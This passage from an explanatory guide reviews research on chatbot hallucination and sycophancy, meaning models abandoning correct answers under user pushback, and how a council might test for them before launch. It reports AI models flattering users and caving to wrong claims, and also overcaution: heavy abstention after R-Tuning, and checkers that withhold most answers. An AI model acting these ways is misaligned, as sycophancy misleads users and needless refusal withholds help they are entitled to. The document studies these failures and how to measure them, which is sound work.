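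The adaptive reward also worked on biomedical questions, which the training had not covered. Wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, and right answers rose slightly. But training can also make a model too cautious. An older method, R-Tuning, trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it seems unable to answer. On multiple-choice science questions, the model abstained 87.8% of the time after this training, although it had answered 81.7% correctly before.

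### Filtering answers before users see them

A council that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it, but it can add a checker that withholds doubtful answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues trained one for Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). It estimates the chance that an answer is right and releases the answer only if the estimate is above a threshold. The researchers tested thresholds of 65% and 85% and averaged the results.

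On trivia questions, the model with only an instruction about when to abstain gave about 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones per 100 questions. With the checker, it gave about 26 right and between four and five wrong. The checker removed most of the errors but left 69 out of 100 questions unanswered.

The checker, which Terven and colleagues had trained and calibrated only on trivia, did much worse on a second set of questions. At the 85% threshold, no more than about 15% of the released answers should have been wrong, but 33.8% were, and the checker released answers to only 4.3% of the questions. The automatic grading overstated the error rate because it rejected correct answers whose wording was not on its list. Even after the researchers corrected a sample of the grades, the system scored no better on the second set than a program that never answers. An operator can't assume that a confidence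 threshold set on someone else's questions will hold for its own.

### Adding retrieval

Wei and colleagues tested their models with and without retrieved documents, which shows what each remedy contributes. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions. (The paper calls the share of wrong answers a hallucination rate, but it covers all questions, including those answered correctly.)

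| | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Qwen2.5 7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither remedy | 32.1% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| Retrieval | 37.7% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Abstention training | 31.0% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |
| Both | 44.4% | 18.8% | 37.6% | 14.6% |

Retrieval alone helped Qwen a great deal. With documents, Llama gave more right answers but no fewer wrong ones, because it abstained less often. The documents seem to have made it more likely to answer even when they did not help. After abstention training, retrieval added 13 right answers per 100 questions for Llama and 19 for Qwen, and hardly changed the number of wrong ones. The two remedies therefore work best together, at least in these small models.

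The trial graded answers but did not test citations. Tools that cite sources still make mistakes, as the study of legal research products found. Links also protect only the users who open them, as the Air Canada case showed.

### Telling the model not to give in

The quickest remedy for capitulation to try is an instruction in the system prompt, which an operator can rewrite in minutes. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but the instruction made no measurable difference. The model abandoned 7.3% of its right answers with the instruction and 7.9% without it, and corrected 14.2% of its wrong answers with it and 13.4% without it. Lee tested this only on a small model with short replies.

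Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, ran a much larger test with three commercial models. They took 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches and added a sentence such as "I think the answer is Yes". They instructed the models not to agree with the user's view unless it was true, and explained when to answer "uncertain". The user stated a belief at the start rather than objecting to an earlier answer, so this tests sycophancy in general, not capitulation.

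The table shows results with reasoning switched on, before and after the researchers added the instruction.

| Model | Right answers, user wrong | Wrong answers, user wrong | Right answers, user right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 56.1% → 63.3% | 41.4% → 33.5% | 71.0% → 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.8% → 51.6% | 26.9% → 22.8% | 63.9% → 57.2% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 63.0% → 58.5% | 31.1% → 31.5% | 73.1% → 69.5% |

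The instruction raised Qwen's score by 7.2 points when the user was wrong, the best result in the study, but lowered it by 6.6 points when the user was right. With the instruction, the user's opinion had almost no effect on Qwen's answers. That was correct in this study, because the researchers had assigned the opinions and they carried no information, but real users' opinions carry some. At these rates, the instruction increases the number of right answers only if users' stated beliefs are right less than about 52% of the time.

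The other two models said "uncertain" more often, so they gave fewer right answers whether the user was right or wrong. DeepSeek also made fewer errors. Doubao did not when the user was wrong, so with reasoning on, the instruction reduced its right answers without any benefit.

### Holding to the facts without coldness

*FIGS* tests firmness and warmth in conversations where an AI model plays the user for five messages and adapts to the replies. In the paper's main example, a manager wants help writing a complaint that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, though there is no evidence of intent. A good reply acknowledges the manager's frustration and keeps the accusation out of the draft.

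With an ordinary system prompt, eight current models failed 26.2% to 64.4% of the scenarios written to test for sycophancy. A prompt that put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4% to 7.4%. These large models evidently respond to instructions far better than Lee's small model did, though the prompts and tests also differed.

The remedy also made the chatbots colder, which the paper measures in separate scenarios as ignoring or distorting what users say about their feelings and circumstances. Gemini's rate of such failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. Coldness may partly explain why people rated the objective persona lower in Naveed and Fain's experiment, but nobody has tested this.

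A third prompt kept the rules about holding a position and added guidance on recognising what the user had shared. Gemini's sycophancy failures fell to 24.9% and Astra's to 8.2%, and neither model was colder than with the ordinary prompt. An operator can therefore avoid most of the coldness by accepting somewhat more sycophancy. The researchers wrote this prompt to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

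The failure rates are also higher than ordinary users would see, because the team wrote two versions of each scenario and, where only one made a DeepSeek model fail, kept that one. Differences between prompts are more reliable, since the team tested every prompt on the same scenarios. No model broke the rule about updating on good evidence under either the ordinary or the accuracy prompt. That is reassuring, but the result doesn't show whether one prompt makes models more stubborn than the other.

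### Changing the model's internal activity

Steering changes the numbers inside a model's network while it writes. Researchers record these numbers when the model keeps an answer and when it drops one, then add the average difference to them during later replies to push the model towards keeping its answer.

Lee found a setting in Qwen3-4B that cut capitulation from 6.1% to zero. It also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. The setting made the model less likely to change any answer, right or wrong. The effect was weak in Qwen3-8B, and in OLMo-2 7B it was no greater than that of a random change.

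Lee then steered Qwen3-4B only when a classifier predicted that its first answer was right. Accuracy rose by at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when he used the answer key to decide when to steer. Steering would be useful with a system that could reliably identify correct answers, but such a system would already have solved most of the problem.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found a similar side effect in Llama 3 8B. Buchan gave the model both sides of 25 topics, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. On seven topics, it agreed with both sides most of the time. Steering the model towards disagreement cut its agreement on those topics by 89%, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% to 20%, depending on which statements are compared. A test that used only false statements would not have shown this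 drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

The prompt asked the model to play a friend and give its opinion instead of a balanced analysis, so some of the agreement probably came from the role. Buchan also found that the two kinds of agreement look different inside the network, but the steering could not separate them. He leaves open whether a more refined method might.

### Training on pressure and evidence together

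In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) used preference training on pairs of replies to retrain four small open models. Some pairs trained the model to keep a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" Others trained it to correct a wrong answer when given a passage supporting the correction.

Training on the first kind alone could make a model much less likely to correct its errors. On a set of fact-checking questions, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's capitulation rate by 32.9 percentage points, but also lowered its correction rate by 53.7 points. Training on both kinds together worked much better overall. It lowered capitulation by slightly less, 26.4 points, and left the correction rate roughly unchanged.

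Joint training did not always work. The paper reports that capitulation and correction did not both improve in seven of 16 combinations of model and question set. Three of the seven involved Qwen3-8B, which rarely gave way before training. Training that model only to resist pressure made it give way more often on all four question sets. Developers should therefore measure how often a model gives way before trying a remedy.

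Ma and colleagues also found that all four models corrected fewer errors when the user presented the supporting passage as a personal claim ("I think...") than when it came as a reference note. Someone who finds the council's page would do better to quote it than to paraphrase it as an opinion.

### What users can do

Chatbots can help users by showing doubt. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. *I Don't Know* (2026) applies this idea to a retrieval system meant to sound less certain when the documents it finds are less relevant. However, relevant documents can still be wrong. Last year's page about a heating grant, for example, may be highly relevant but give the wrong date.

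The case for prompts that tell users to check sources is weaker. GOV.UK Chat shows such reminders with links, but nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varied them. A useful experiment would record both who opened the source and who got the right answer, since people can open a page and still misread it.

Users can also change how they ask. "When does the grant close?" is an open question, while "It closes at the end of April, doesn't it?" gives the chatbot an answer to agree with. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording in controlled experiments at the UK AI Security Institute. Statements produced substantially more sycophancy than questions, and sycophancy rose with the certainty the user expressed. Turning a statement into a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than simply telling the model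 not to be sycophantic. An operator could have software reword users' statements automatically.

Yang and colleagues give the same advice, but only as an inference, since they never compared a neutral question with a leading one.

Figures from Liu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much a user gains by withholding her opinion when she asks a factual question. Suppose her hunch is right half the time. If she asks Qwen a neutral question, with reasoning on, and its answer matches her hunch, the chance that she is right rises to 68%. If she states the hunch first and Qwen agrees, the chance rises to only 63%, or 66% with the anti-sycophancy instruction. For all three models, with reasoning on or off, agreement was stronger evidence for the user's hunch if she had not stated it.

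The rule is therefore fairly well supported, but its benefit is modest, and nobody has shown that following it improves people's decisions in real life. The rule also can't supply a fact the model lacks. Users should still give the relevant facts, so Maria should state her savings and quote the council's page, and leave out only her guess at the answer.

### What to test before launch

Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for an operator's own test. On medical questions, *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that sycophancy varied more from question to question than from model to model. The rate was 16.6% for questions about epidemiology and risk factors and between 1.8% and 5.5% for every other category. A council should therefore test the complete product, including its retrieval and system prompt, using questions its residents ask and answers its staff have checked.

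Suppose it prepares 500 questions, and the chatbot gets 440 right and 35 wrong, and abstains on 25. The chatbot gives seven wrong answers per 100 questions, and its hallucination rate is 58% (35 of the 60 questions it didn't get right). Staff should read all 35 errors and sort them by the harm they could do. They should also read the abstentions, because a chatbot that declines to answer simple questions will send people back to the phone line.

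Objecting to the 440 right answers would measure the capitulation rate to within about three percentage points if that rate were 10%. But 35 wrong answers are too few to measure the correction rate, which would have a margin of error of up to 17 points. The team could add cases by inserting wrong answers into the conversation as if the chatbot had given them, and then supplying the right page. This would probably overstate how often the chatbot corrects its own errors, since it may know the right answer to many of those questions.

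Some conversations should be long, with a simulated user who keeps raising new arguments. Recording the answer after one, three and ten objections would show how quickly the chatbot abandons right answers. In other conversations, the user should offer the correct page after several bad arguments, to test whether a chatbot that resisted them all can still recognise a good one. *FIGS* includes a simulator, an automated judge and code that a technical team could adapt. Lee recommends letting the model write full replies and reporting corrections alongside capitulations, because short replies hid many of the corrections in his tests.

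The trial also needs control conversations, in which the simulated user asks the chatbot to check its answer without suggesting that the answer is wrong. If the chatbot abandons right answers as often in these as it does under pushback, its answers are unstable even without pressure, and an instruction to resist pressure is unlikely to help.

The council should decide in advance what results it will accept, with stricter limits for deadlines and income rules than for office opening hours. It should also hold back some of the questions while it adjusts the system prompt, so that the final score comes from questions the prompt was not written to pass. It should rerun the whole test when the supplier changes the model.
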